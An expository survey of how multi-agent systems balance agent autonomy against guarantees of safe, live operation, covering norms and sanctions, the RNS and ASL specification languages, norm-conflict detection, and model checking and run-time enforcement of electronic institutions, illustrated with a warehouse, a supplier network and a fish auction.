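# Agent autonomy and guaranteed operation in multi-agent systems

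## Agents, roles, norms and what it means to guarantee operation

A multi-agent system is a computer system in which several programs, called agents, work side by side and choose their own actions. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent as a goal-oriented, autonomous entity that communicates with other agents and that perceives and acts on things in a shared environment. Engineers use this design when no single program can sensibly run everything centrally, because the information is spread across many places or the parts belong to different owners. The paper's example is a vaccination campaign in which clinics, patients, cold stores and scheduling services each bring their own software and rules.

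Agents that decide for themselves can work around a breakdown without waiting for instructions, but they also make the whole system harder to predict. *Organizing Multiagent Systems* (Vázquez-Salceda, Dignum and Dignum, 2005) observes that if a system consists only of agents pursuing their own goals, nobody can predict its final behaviour or specify it from outside, which is unacceptable in a hospital or a police force. The problem is how much freedom the agents can have while somebody can still show that the system will keep working.

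In a small warehouse with ten carts, for example, a separate agent controls each cart. Each order appears on a shared board as a job to fetch a particular box from its shelf and bring it to the packing table. At any moment, an agent can take a job, continue its current one, hand a job over to another agent, refuse an offer or wait. Each agent chooses for itself which job to take, based on its battery level, its distance from the shelf and the jobs that other agents have already claimed.

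An agent's *autonomy* is the range of choices that its designers and the system's rules leave to it. An agent that may take any job on the board has more autonomy than one that must take the nearest job, and an agent on a fixed route to a fixed shelf has almost none. Specifying this range exactly without removing it is a separate problem. *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics* (Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, 2008) uses the word slightly differently, to mean that each agent pursues its own objectives. It also makes an equally important assumption, that outsiders may not know how an agent works inside. If the ten carts come from four manufacturers, the warehouse operator sees only what each cart does and which messages it sends.

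### Roles, norms and the organisation

A *role* is a position with tasks, rights and duties that different agents can fill. In *A Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design*, Wooldridge, Jennings and Kinny compare it to an office such as that of prime minister, which stays while its holders change. One individual can hold several roles, and several individuals can share one. In their method, a role has responsibilities (what the holder has to achieve), permissions (what information it may read or alter) and protocols (how it may interact with other roles). In the warehouse, carriers move boxes, a dispatcher posts jobs and finds new takers for abandoned ones, and a marshal gives carts permission to enter the narrow aisles. Any of the ten agents can fill any of these three roles.

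A *norm* is a rule about what the holder of a role must, may or must not do. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre point out in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that norms usually apply to roles rather than individual agents. A new cart is therefore subject to the carriers' norms as soon as it becomes a carrier. In the warehouse, a carrier must not enter an aisle without clearance from the marshal. A carrier that has taken a job must deliver the box or hand the job over within ten minutes. It may hand a job over whenever its battery runs low.

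Other rules define what an action counts as. When one cart offers a job to another and the other confirms, the exchange counts as a transfer of responsibility, and the ten-minute limit then applies to the second cart. An *institution* is a set of rules that defines what actions count as and governs how agents interact, and software often enforces it. Dastani and colleagues write the norms themselves as rules of this kind, in which a fact about the environment, such as an agent being on a train without a ticket, counts as a violation, which is an institutional fact.

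The roles, the relations between them and the norms make up the *organisation*. Designers describe it separately from the agents, partly because agents come and go and partly because the system's owner often has no say in how they work. An explicit list of norms also makes the system easier to maintain, because the designer can edit the list when the rules change. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues use the allocation of donor organs as one of their examples, where national and international regulations sometimes conflict and change over time. If those regulations exist only as a chain of design decisions in the code, a change in the law becomes very hard to trace through the system.

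The stated aim of OMNI (Organizational Model for Normative Institutions) is to balance global organisational requirements with the autonomy of agents. Its designers found existing methods one-sided. Some focused on the single agent and gave little help with the society around it. Others, including the institution-building tool ISLANDER, fixed interactions in protocols so rigid that agents could make no choices of their own.

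Much of the balance in OMNI depends on how a designer words an objective. The organisation specifies *landmarks*, which are descriptions of states to reach, and lets the agent decide how to reach them. A designer who splits a role into sub-roles should stop while each objective can still be reached in several ways, as with "the box stands on packing table 2 by noon". An agent whose objective is "drive four metres, turn left, lift" becomes an ordinary program that cannot react when circumstances change.

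An agent enters an OMNI society through a social contract, much as an employee joins a company through a labour contract. The contract specifies the role, the period, any special conditions and the sanctions for breaking norms. The society's designer does not design the agents and can influence their behaviour only through norms, rules and sanctions. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues therefore accept that actual behaviour may differ from what was intended. An explicit contract makes it possible to check whether the society behaves as designed, but does not guarantee that it will.

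### Operability, safety and liveness

Engineers use *operability* to mean the ability to keep a plant or machine in safe and reliable working order. Here it means, more narrowly, that a multi-agent system as a whole stays able to do its job, without entering a forbidden state or coming to a standstill. Researchers seldom use the term and write instead of behavioural guarantees, liveness or dependability. For example, *A Multi-Agent Framework for Dependable Adaptation of Evolving System Architectures* (Johnson, Sinha and colleagues, 2015) concerns verifying a system again after someone adds, removes or modifies a component.

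Exact terms for the two halves of the definition come from the theory of concurrent programs. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such runs. A *safety property* is a statement that something bad never happens. If a run violates it, there is an identifiable point at which the damage is done:

for every run σ outside P there is an i such that no continuation of the first i states of σ lies in P.

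A *liveness property* is a statement that something good eventually happens. Here no finite beginning is ever beyond repair:

for every finite sequence of states α there is a continuation β such that αβ lies in P.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In their proof, the safety property is the smallest one that contains P, and the liveness property consists of all runs that are either in P or outside that safety property. Any requirement on the warehouse's runs therefore splits into a safety part and a liveness part.

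Temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, gives both parts a compact form. With A for "on every possible run", G for "always" and F for "eventually", the warehouse needs at least these:

- AG ¬(two carts in the same narrow aisle)
- AG (job j is posted → AF job j is delivered)

In *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025) apply the pattern of the second formula to agents built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. The requirement is that every user request eventually gets a response. The split between liveness and safety also works for a single role. Wooldridge and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that looks after an office coffee machine. Its liveness responsibility is to repeatedly fill the pot, inform the workers, check the stock and wait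 until the pot is empty, in an endless cycle. Its safety responsibility is to keep the stock of coffee from ever reaching zero.

If the agent in the marshal's role fails and nobody replaces it, the carriers still obey the aisle rule, so they stop at the aisles and wait for clearance that never comes. No carts collide or enter without permission, but the boxes stay on the shelves. The warehouse is safe but not operable. Surfing Complexity's *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024), a blog post on a specification language, gives the everyday example of a traffic light stuck on red. The light never shows green to both streets at once, but the waiting driver can never go.

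Alpern and Schneider class freedom from deadlock as a safety property, like freedom from collisions, because a deadlock is a definite, identifiable event. A system can avoid deadlock forever and still violate liveness by getting nothing done. Allegrini and colleagues describe a case in which agent A delegates a task to agent B, which delegates it back to A, and the cycle halts all progress. Two carts with low batteries could do the same with a box all night, each handing the job over after nine minutes. Every hand-over would be permitted and every carrier would meet its deadline, but the customer would get no parcel. Checking that agents comply with the norms is therefore not enough to show that the system works.

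Adding a deadline also changes the classification. "Every box eventually arrives" is a liveness property, which no finite record of the warehouse can refute, since a missing box may still come. "Every box arrives within an hour" is a safety property, because a box that hasn't arrived after an hour refutes it. The driver at the red light has no deadline, so he can't tell a slow light from a broken one.

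### Making the norms hold

Stating a norm does not guarantee that agents will follow it. Dastani and colleagues use a train station to illustrate the two main remedies. Under *regimentation*, the system makes violations impossible, for example with a gate that keeps anyone without a ticket off the platform. Under *enforcement*, passengers can enter the platform without paying, but the system detects and fines them, with a higher fine for those who board the train. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) uses the terms regimented and regulated norm enforcement for the same distinction.

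The aisle rule in the warehouse is easy to regiment. A controller between the agents and the motors drops any command that would take a cart into an aisle without clearance. The ten-minute rule cannot be regimented, because no controller can force a box to arrive on time. Grossi and colleagues give another example, the norm of returning library books within two weeks. When an agent breaks such a norm, the system can only record the lateness and respond, perhaps by moving the late carrier to the back of the queue for good jobs.

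Where a designer can choose, regimentation reduces agents' autonomy, drastically so in the view of Dastani and colleagues, while enforcement works only if the system can observe the violation. Regimentation is usually thought to make a system more predictable but less flexible and less efficient, though Grossi and colleagues caution that researchers rarely study such assumptions formally. They also describe an option in between, the retarded precondition, where the system lets an action happen, checks the result and undoes the action if the result is forbidden. This suits a database, which can roll back an update. It would also suit a wrong booking on the job board, but not a collision between two carts, which cannot be undone.

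Enforcement does not guarantee that agents will follow norms. *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues, 2013) describes norm-aware agents, which weigh their goals against norms and sanctions and will break a norm and accept the penalty if that serves them better overall. With such agents, the designer can promise that a sanction will follow each detected violation, but must know something about the agents' preferences to promise that violations will be rare. Raising the penalty also has limits. Grossi and colleagues note that if sanctions are too high, nothing remains to deter an agent that has already broken the norm once.

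Regimentation secures a safety property but can damage liveness. In the warehouse without a marshal, the regimented aisle rule keeps every cart out. If the operator had enforced the rule with fines instead, one of the carriers might have entered the aisle, paid the fine and delivered the box, at some risk of meeting another cart that had made the same choice.

### Changing the organisation

The obvious remedy for the missing marshal is to give the role to another agent. Changing role assignments, structure or norms while the system is in use is called *reorganisation*. In *Reorganisation and Self-organisation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Picard, Hübner and colleagues distinguish it from *self-organisation*, in which no one works with an explicit description of the organisation. In a reorganisation, for example, a supervising program might read such a description in the form of a table of roles,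 find the marshal's post vacant and appoint agent 7. Designers can specify this procedure in advance, and the agents can carry it out themselves if they know the organisation and can change it.

In self-organisation, agents have information only about their own surroundings. If each cart only avoids crowded aisles and prefers jobs near its last delivery, some carts may serve only the north side after a week, although nobody assigned them there and no table records it. Picard and colleagues give the ant colony as the model from nature. They place self-organisation at the full-adaptation end of a spectrum and organisation specified by a designer at the full-checkability end. Designers who specify the organisation can check behaviour against it but cannot foresee every change it will need. If they let order emerge instead, the system adapts, but they have trouble showing that it will ever settle.

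Changes also differ in how much the designer knows about them beforehand, which determines what a verifier can check. If a change is predefined, like a football team's agreement to switch formation in the thirtieth minute, both formations can be inspected before the match. In a controlled change, the designer knows the trigger and the procedure but not the moment or the outcome, so the verifier has to check the procedure. For an emergent change, the verifier has no list of future organisations to check. Even a controlled change leaves awkward questions, such as what an agent should do with the commitments of a role that the new organisation has abolished. If the warehouse drops the marshal's role while three carts are waiting for clearance, somebody has to decide who answers them.

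The agents in a system can change while the rules stay the same. In *Reasoning about the Dynamics of Self-organizing Multi-agent Systems*, Luo, Liao and Meyer (2021) warn that new participants may bring an open, self-organising system into an undesired state. Verifying such a system takes a lot of computation, so they ask which properties still hold after agents are replaced, so that earlier results can be reused.

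### Why freedom makes verification harder

The problem takes so much computation because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each of n agents can choose among k actions, a single step has k × k × … × k = kⁿ possible combinations of actions. If each agent can also hold any of r roles, there are rⁿ ways to assign the roles, which gives kⁿ × rⁿ combinations in total.

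| Warehouse | Combinations in one step |
|---|---|
| 3 agents, 5 actions each | 5³ = 125 |
| 10 agents, 5 actions each | 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 |
| 10 agents, 5 actions each, any of 3 roles | 3¹⁰ × 5¹⁰ = 576,650,390,625 |
| 10 agents, fixed roles, only 2 actions left to each | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 |

Two successive steps of the ten-agent warehouse with fixed roles allow about 95 trillion sequences. These figures overstate the work somewhat, because two carts cannot both take the same job, many sequences end in the same state, and a good tool examines each state only once. But the number of states can also grow exponentially with the number of agents. If each of n agents can be in m situations, the system can be in up to mⁿ states. The last row of the table shows what a verifier gains from restricting the agents. Only regimentation brings that gain, because it removes actions from the count. An enforced norm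 leaves every forbidden action possible and adds violations and sanctions to the states the verifier has to examine.

### Model checking, proof and monitoring

*Model checking* automatically explores every reachable state of a model to test whether a property holds. The designer supplies the model, often as a finite-state machine, and the property, usually in temporal logic. The tool searches the graph of states for a path that violates the property, and any such path gives the designer a concrete sequence of steps to study. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) cites a case in which researchers checked the decision-making program of a pilotless aircraft against the requirements for human pilots. Because the method visits every state, it is directly affected by the growth in the table, known as state explosion. It also cannot check behaviour that the model omits. According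 to *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), the guarantee covers all possible executions, provided that the actual execution respects the model. One variant, program model checking, narrows the gap between model and execution by examining the real program, as *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) explains. The verifier then needs the program, which the owner of ten carts from four manufacturers may not have.

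*Deductive proof* replaces the search with an argument. A person writes a proof that the system meets its requirements, and a program called a proof assistant checks it. For a safety property, the argument rests on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every possible action preserves. For the aisle rule, the invariant could be "at most one cart holds the clearance for each aisle", and the same proof works for ten carts or ten thousand. A liveness proof relies instead on a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever. The warehouse has no such quantity, since the two carts can pass a box to and fro endlessly. If a new norm allows each job only three hand-overs, the number of hand-overs left is such a quantity, and the fourth carrier has to deliver the box, assuming that it complies and that its battery lasts. The norm makes the proof possible by slightly reducing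 the carts' autonomy. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) rates the assurance from theorem provers as unrivalled, but adds that the effort and expertise they demanded had historically limited their use in industry.

*Run-time verification* checks a system's behaviour against a formal property while it runs. A monitor needs no access to an agent's internals and no list of all possible states, which makes it attractive for agents built on language models. The software in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) checks concrete conditions on the messages that negotiating agents exchange, which is practical in a live system but not formally complete. A monitor observes only one run, up to the present, so it can detect violations of safety but not of liveness. It can report that a cart has entered an aisle without clearance, but not that a box will not arrive, unless the designer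 has set a deadline. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) found run-time monitoring to be the most mature way of enforcing safety on language-model agents, though its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a plan.

Designers can also combine these methods, or build the system so that certain faults cannot arise. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) presents a language for describing how agents exchange messages, and a procedure that turns such a description into a program for each agent. The resulting system is free of deadlock by construction. The paper suggests monitors for the language-model components, whose behaviour the method cannot verify in advance, and leaves calls to a language model that never return for future work.

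## Specifying how much autonomy an agent has

A designer has to specify how much freedom agents have before anyone can check what they will do with it. Nickles, Rovatsos and Weiß (2002), in *A Schema for Specifying Computational Autonomy*, point out that this specification can fail in two opposite ways, a problem they call the *autonomy specification dilemma*. If the specification is too rigid, it suppresses choices that the agent needs, and "objects are made out of agents", where an object is an ordinary software component with no choice of its own. If it is too generous, it allows choices that the agent does not need, and "agents are made out of objects". Either mistake makes the finished system unlikely to meet its requirements.

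In the warehouse, a cart on a fixed route cannot drive around a fallen box, while a cart that may pick any packing table can bring an order to a table where nobody is packing it. The designer cannot solve this by listing the right action for every situation, because engineers use agents mainly where they cannot foresee every situation. Yan (2025) still lists balancing agents' autonomy against the system's objectives among the main challenges in regulating agents.

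### How the notation works

Nickles and colleagues respond with a notation called RNS ("Roles, Norms, Sanctions"). A specification begins with a *role space*, the list of all roles open to the agents. An agent can take on and give up roles over time. Each role is a collection of activities, and each activity has a list of statements that pair a norm with an optional sanction. The norm is a permission (the agent may do this), an obligation (it must) or an interdiction (it must not), and the designer can add a condition under which it applies. The sanction is a reward or a punishment.

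Some statements apply to every holder of the role at all times. RNS marks them IND, for independent. Others, marked DEP for dependent, take effect only when another agent requests the activity or requests that the holder refrain from it. A dependent statement names the role that the requesting agent must have, so a manager's request can create a duty where a colleague's creates none. Here is one from a supplier's activity of delivering goods:

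`<DEP EACH> : NORM <O> <quantity ≤ 100> + SANC <PU> <withdraw role>`

If any agent (EACH) requests a delivery of at most 100 units, the supplier has an obligation (O) to make it. The punishment (PU) for not delivering is loss of the role. Under this statement, the request alone creates the obligation, so the supplier cannot avoid it by declining. In most protocols for conversations between agents, as Nickles and colleagues note, an agent takes on an obligation only by explicitly accepting a request.

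RNS has four types of activity:

- *Basic activities* are the work itself, such as delivering material or opening a database.
- *Request activities* ask other agents to do something or to refrain from it.
- *Sanctioning activities* punish or reward agents for breaking or keeping norms.
- *Change activities* add, delete or replace the norms and sanctions attached to an activity.

Requests, sanctions and changes can target activities of any type, including one another, so a designer can specify a request for a request, or a rule about who may change the rules. In one example, an agent may add a statement to every activity in the role space that lets the president forbid that activity, with exclusion as the penalty for disobeying. Once an agent has used that power, the freedom of all the others is less secure than under the original specification. To know what an agent may do next month, one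 therefore has to consider which rules other agents could change by then.

### The supplier example

The paper's main example has US suppliers, European suppliers and an assembly manager. Three statements govern a US supplier's deliveries:

| When it applies | Norm | Condition | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | The supplier may deliver | None | None |
| Any agent requests a delivery | The supplier must deliver | At most 100 units | Loss of the role |
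| An assembly manager requests that the supplier not deliver | The supplier must not deliver | The material is steel | A fine |

These lines define the supplier's autonomy quite exactly. The supplier must deliver if a customer orders 50 units of copper, but is free to deliver or refuse if the customer orders 300.

The manager's autonomy is also limited, since an assembly manager may issue the ban only for steel with a poor rating. In the paper's sample request, the manager tells two US suppliers, Dr Meyer and Mr Black, to refuse steel orders of up to 500 units. An extended version puts the board of directors above the manager, so the board's decision reaches the suppliers only if a board member and the manager both do their duty. Once the board has decided, a board member must request the ban from the manager or face exclusion from the board, and the manager must then pass it on to the suppliers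 or face a reprimand.

### An order that the supplier can neither fill nor refuse

A conflict between norms follows from the three statements by Nickles and colleagues, although they do not work through it. Suppose the steel has a poor rating and the manager has issued the ban. A customer, another agent in the same role space, requests 50 units of steel from Dr Meyer. Dr Meyer must deliver because 50 is less than 100, but is also forbidden to deliver because the material is steel.

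| Dr Meyer's choice | Duty to the customer | Manager's ban | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | Kept | Broken | A fine |
| Refuse | Broken | Kept | Loss of the role |

The outcome now depends on the punishments. If the fine is less than the role is worth, a self-interested supplier delivers the steel and pays the fine. The ban then works only for orders between 101 and 500 units, so the customer can still get 300 units of poor steel by ordering 100 units three times.

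Obeying the manager could be worse for the system. In another of the paper's examples, certain agents can withdraw the role from any supplier that fails to deliver an order of up to 100 units, and they earn a bonus each time they do. The example makes no exception for deliveries that a manager has forbidden. If Dr Meyer and Mr Black are the only US suppliers and both respect the ban, two small orders for steel can leave the role empty. The US supply of every other material then stops too, although no agent has malfunctioned. A role-space manager can forbid the punishment, but only if it notices the problem in time.

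### Predictability without a guarantee

Removing the conflict would still not guarantee that suppliers deliver. Nickles and colleagues treat roles as a way to describe desired behaviour and make agents predictable, but say that roles do not exclude unexpected or undesirable behaviour, because autonomy, taken seriously, includes autonomy against norms. An agent may break a norm deliberately or by accident. Two agents may also fill the same role differently while keeping to all its norms. RNS assumes nothing about how agents work internally, so it gives the designer no grounds for promising what any of them will do.

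RNS therefore relies on enforcement, and its predictability depends on how well its sanctions work. A customer can expect a delivery because the supplier would otherwise lose its role. That expectation is weak if the supplier was about to leave anyway, or if the agents entitled to punish it do not do so. Punishing is itself an activity in RNS, and the designer may have permitted it without requiring it.

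*Operational modelling of agent autonomy* (Weiss, Fischer and colleagues, 2006), a chapter in Müller and Zambonelli's *Agent-Oriented Software Engineering VI*, presents a closely related language, ASL (Autonomy Specification Language), and closes part of this gap. An authority constantly monitors the norms, and a violation automatically triggers a demand for a fine. An agent that refuses to pay faces a further sanction. The last resort is a *grounding sanction*, such as withdrawal of the role, which the system must always be able to carry out. So even a system that lets agents break its norms needs one sanction that they cannot resist, and the designer has to regiment it.

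### What the notation offers and lacks

Nickles and colleagues recommend RNS for the early stage of a project, when developers collect and analyse requirements. They expect it to make developers think about autonomy, prevent misunderstandings with clients and programmers, expose faults that autonomous behaviour could cause, and help to clarify who is liable when an agent acts for a human user. RNS applies to any subject area and favours neither more autonomy nor less. They support these claims with argument and small examples, but no trial on a real project. The claim about faults is still believable, since anyone can find the steel conflict by comparing the three lines on deliveries by hand.

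They also name two critical deficiencies of RNS. It cannot state relations between roles, such as superior and subordinate, and it does not help developers find or avoid conflicts between norms. The two are connected in the supplier example, where the notation does not rank the manager above the customer and so does not determine whose request Dr Meyer should follow.

### Finding conflicts before the system runs

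The group was already planning a tool to detect such conflicts automatically. *Capturing Agent Autonomy in Roles and XML* (2003) describes XRNS, a program that generates RNS specifications in XML, a structured text format. Developers can read these specifications, and suitably equipped agents can process them directly.

ASL also includes a procedure for finding conflicts. According to the chapter in Müller and Zambonelli, two statements about the same activity potentially conflict if their norms are of different types and both conditions can be true at once. This test flags all three pairs of statements about the supplier's deliveries. The permission conflicts with the obligation if the supplier would rather not deliver, and with the ban if it would rather deliver. The obligation and the ban conflict whatever the supplier prefers.

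For n activities with at most m statements each, the procedure needs at most n × m² comparisons. A system with 200 activities and five statements on each needs no more than 200 × 25 = 5,000 comparisons, far fewer than the millions of combined actions open to ten warehouse carts in a single step. The number is so much smaller because the procedure compares rules without tracing what agents do. A single comparison can still be slow, because the time it takes may grow exponentially with the number of variables the two conditions share.

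Once the designer has found a conflict, ASL allows it to be settled by ranking the types of norm, the roles or the individual statements. If managers rank above customers, the ban takes precedence and Dr Meyer may refuse the steel. Ranking obligations above bans is simpler, but it would favour the customer here and override bans wherever else the two conflict. Ranking roles cannot settle a conflict within a single role.

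Another remedy is to narrow one of the norms. Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2008), in *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, define a conflict as an overlap. An obligation and a prohibition conflict if they can concern the same agent, role and action, if their conditions can hold together, and if they are in force at the same time. Their method cuts the overlap out of one norm and leaves the rest in place. For Dr Meyer, the overlap is steel in quantities of up to 100 units, which leaves two possible repairs:

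- Keep the duty to deliver and narrow the ban to steel orders with 100 < quantity ≤ 500.
- Keep the ban and narrow the duty, while the ban lasts, to orders with quantity ≤ 100 and material ≠ steel.

Both options make the rules consistent, but only the second keeps poor steel away from customers who order in small lots. The choice depends on why the manager wanted the ban, which the specification does not record. Narrowing can also break a new norm into many pieces, up to cⁿ if it conflicts with n existing norms that each have c conditions. Ten norms with three conditions each could produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 pieces, though Vasconcelos and colleagues think so many conflicts are unlikely in practice.

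In *Specifying the Intertwining of Cooperation and Autonomy in Agent-based Systems*, Weiss, Nickles and colleagues (2006) built detection and resolution at design time into the schema. Their version, RNS2, is formally based on deontic logic, the logic of permission and obligation.

Comparing statements about one activity misses conflicts that depend on how activities relate to each other. Vasconcelos and colleagues give the example of an agent that may move between two places but must not fly, when flying is the only way to get there. Santos, Zahn and colleagues (2018), in *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, add that two obligations can also conflict if one agent cannot perform both. Dr Meyer would face such a conflict if two customers each ordered 100 units of copper and only 150 were in stock. In their survey, they found no single best method and advise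 choosing one to suit the system and the kinds of norm it needs. Designers may miss some conflicts altogether. Belchior and da Silva (2017), in *Detection of Runtime Normative Conflict in Multi-Agent Systems based on Execution Scenarios*, describe a kind that earlier work on the design phase had not investigated.

### What a verifier would still need

A developer can use an RNS specification to determine whether a given delivery was obligatory, optional or forbidden, provided that the norms do not conflict. The specification alone cannot prove that customers will get their copper, because a verifier needs a model of what each action changes and a property to test. The norms require Dr Meyer to deliver, but they do not specify that a delivery reduces the stock or that an empty store makes the next delivery impossible.

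ASL also lacks explicit time. The supplier example sets no deadline, so an agent has no agreed time at which to punish a late supplier. The ASL chapter in Müller and Zambonelli lists explicit time as a future improvement, along with a formal semantics, which would give every statement an exact mathematical meaning. The semantics would prepare for model checking, which ASL did not yet have.

A verifier would also have to decide how far to assume that agents obey the norms. A proof that assumes they keep every norm doesn't cover a supplier that prefers to break one and pay the fine. Desen, a framework by Kafali, Ajmeri and Singh, checks a system's requirements while allowing for agents that may violate the norms.

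## Checking the rules when the agents are unknown

Anyone's agent may enter an open system, so a verifier cannot read the agents' programs to find out whether they will follow the norms. An online fish auction, for example, might admit buyers' agents from fifty firms, none of which will show its bidding software to the others. The operator can inspect only the rules before the auction opens, so any guarantee has to follow from the rules alone.

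An *electronic institution* is a set of such rules in a form that software can apply. *Communicating Open Systems*, by d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, presents it as the software counterpart of the conventional institutions that people use to coordinate. Bidders at an auction, for example, do not need to know each other's motives as long as they all know what a raised hand commits them to.

### Rules written as scenes

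The Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Bellaterra, near Barcelona, developed ISLANDER, a language and graphical editor for electronic institutions. One of the institute's test cases is the fish auction in Blanes, Spain. *Model Checking Electronic Institutions* (Huget, Esteva and colleagues, 2002) describes the four parts of an ISLANDER specification. The *dialogic framework* lists the roles and the messages that agents may exchange, in a shared vocabulary. A *scene* is a conversation with a fixed protocol, such as admission to the auction. The *performative structure* connects the scenes and determines which roles may move from one to another. The *norms* define what an agent must do because of a message it sent earlier; for example, a buyer who makes a winning bid must pay the seller that amount.

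Only the institution's own staff agents can fill internal roles. Agents from outside must take external roles, such as buyer. The operator therefore knows the inner workings of the staff agents but not those of the outside agents.

Each scene is a graph whose arrows are messages. This is the scene in which buyers ask a staff member, the buyer admitter, to let them into the auction:

| State | Possible next message | New state |
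|---|---|---|
| W0, start | A buyer requests admission with a login and password | W1 |
| W1, request pending | The admitter accepts | W2 |
| W1, request pending | The admitter refuses and gives a reason | W3 |
| W2, last request accepted | A buyer makes a new request | W1 |
| W2, last request accepted | The admitter announces that the auction is closed | W4 |
| W3, last request refused | A buyer makes a new request | W1 |
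| W3, last request refused | The admitter announces that the auction is closed | W4 |
| W4, end | None | None |

The protocol mentions roles and no particular agents, so different groups can use the same scene at the same time.

### From a scene to a model checker

Huget and colleagues built a prototype tool called *trans*, which prepares such a scene for SPIN, a widely used model checker. The translation has four steps:

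1. trans reads the text of the scene and turns its graph into a program in MABLE, a language for multi-agent systems that resembles C. The program keeps the current state in one variable, and where several messages are possible, it picks one arbitrarily.
2. trans adds claims about the program, one for each state.
3. The MABLE compiler translates the program into PROMELA, the input language of SPIN, and the claims into linear temporal logic.
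4. SPIN tests the claims, and trans extracts the results and passes them back to the ISLANDER editor.

The property of interest is that the scene can end properly from whatever state it is in. Linear temporal logic makes statements about all runs, so it has no direct way to express that some run reaches the end. trans therefore claims the opposite and hopes that SPIN will refute it. For state W3, the claim is:

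G (state = W3 → G ¬exit)

The claim is that once the scene reaches W3, it never ends properly. Any counterexample is a run that passes through W3 and then ends properly. One such run is enough to show that W3 is not a dead end, because what can happen next depends only on the current state. If SPIN refutes all five claims, the scene has no dead ends.

Huget and colleagues do not give SPIN's output, state counts or running times for the admission scene, but the scene is small enough to check by hand. A request, an acceptance and the closing announcement lead from W0 to W4, and the other states are closer still. All five claims are therefore false, as hoped.

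A scene that can end may still never do so. Huget and colleagues mention a stronger claim that a designer could add, that the scene always gets from W2 to W4 eventually. This claim is false in the graph because, after W2, a buyer can make a new request, and requests and refusals can then alternate forever. It becomes true only if the admitter is sure to announce the close at some point. The operator can make sure of that for a staff agent by inspecting its program, but nobody could do so for a buyer's agent.

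The paper's other example is a shutdown scene. An agent called the terminator tells everyone that the application is about to close. Three role-holders, the accountant, the agora-keeper and the cerberus, each confirm, in any order, and the terminator then announces that the application has closed. The graph needs one state for each combination of confirmations received so far (2³ = 8), plus one before the first announcement and one after the last, for a total of 10. With ten role-holders, it would need 2¹⁰ + 2 = 1,026. As before, trans generates the claims about ending properly. This graph has no loops, so every path through it leads to the end.

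The shutdown scene can still hang in a way that these claims cannot expose. Its specification allows at most one accountant but sets no minimum, and the scene cannot end without the accountant's confirmation. If nobody fills the role, the terminator waits forever, like the carts in the warehouse without a marshal. SPIN cannot find this fault because the program from trans contains only one agent, which makes every move in the scene. Huget and colleagues state that they check only the structure of scenes, not the agents in them.

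Viganò's *A Metamodel for Verifying Institutions* makes a related objection. An arrow in an electronic institution stands for a message that an agent may send, but the 2002 translation treats it as a move that some agent must make. The model checker can then confirm a property that the real institution lacks, or reject one that it has.

The prototype also ignores norms. Two years later, Esteva, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2004), in *Norm Consistency in Electronic Institutions*, showed how to include them. They treat a run of the institution as a dialogue, a sequence of messages with times, and define two forms of norm:

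- *Integrity norm:* certain messages sent ∧ certain conditions → violation
- *Obligation:* certain messages sent ∧ certain conditions → certain other messages sent later

Their method checks whether any dialogue that the scenes allow complies with the norms. The two parts of a specification can easily conflict, since the norms require certain messages and the performative structure determines who can send them. For instance, if the structure gave buyers no way into the payment scene, no auction that ended in a sale could comply with the duty to pay.

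### Enforcing the scenes at run time

Checking the graph is of little use if agents can depart from it. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) presents software that prevents this by mediating between the agents and the institution. The software can interpret any institution specification, so engineers do not have to write new enforcement software for each market. *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions* (Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, 2005) describes tools for engineering such institutions.

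AMELI gives each agent a *governor*, a program through which all of the agent's messages to the institution must pass. The governor keeps its own copy of the institution's current state. When its agent sends a message, the governor checks it against the moves the rules allow at that point. It passes a valid message to the program that manages the scene and blocks one that breaks the rules. If a buyer repeats its request while the admitter is still deciding, the scene is in W1, where no arrow allows a request, so the second request has no effect.

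This is regimentation, and it keeps real runs within the model. In the admission scene, for example, the admitter can accept only after a request. That safety property follows from the graph, and the governors enforce it on every buyer's agent, including badly written and hostile ones. The operator must trust the governors and the specification, but not the buyers.

Governors can only hold messages back. If the accountant never confirms the shutdown, its governor has nothing to pass on, and the scene does not advance. Similarly, a governor can stop a buyer from doing other things before it has paid, but it cannot make the buyer pay.

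### Institutional power

Francesco Viganò and Marco Colombetti developed a method that covers norms agents may break. It relies on *institutional power*, the ability to make an act count officially. Anybody at a meeting can say "the meeting is open", but this opens the meeting only if the chair says it. In the warehouse, any cart could send the message "aisle 3 is clear", but only the marshal's message counts as a clearance.

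*Symbolic Model Checking of Institutions* (Viganò and Colombetti, 2007) distinguishes power from permission. An agent that performs a forbidden act commits a violation but still changes the official state of affairs, whereas an agent that lacks the power to perform the act changes nothing. In the paper's example, two customers at a fish auction accept the same price, but only one has enough credit. An earlier formal version of the auction forbids customers to bid more than they can afford, but counts such bids anyway. The auctioneer then has two bids and must start again at a higher price, even though only one customer can pay. The paper instead gives customers the power to bid only when they have enough credit, so the poorer customer's message doesn't count as a bid and the other customer gets the fish.

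An institution can therefore regiment an official act without a physical barrier by taking away an agent's power to perform it. For example, it can decide that a cart's message does not count as a clearance. This does not work for acts that take effect without recognition, such as causing a collision.

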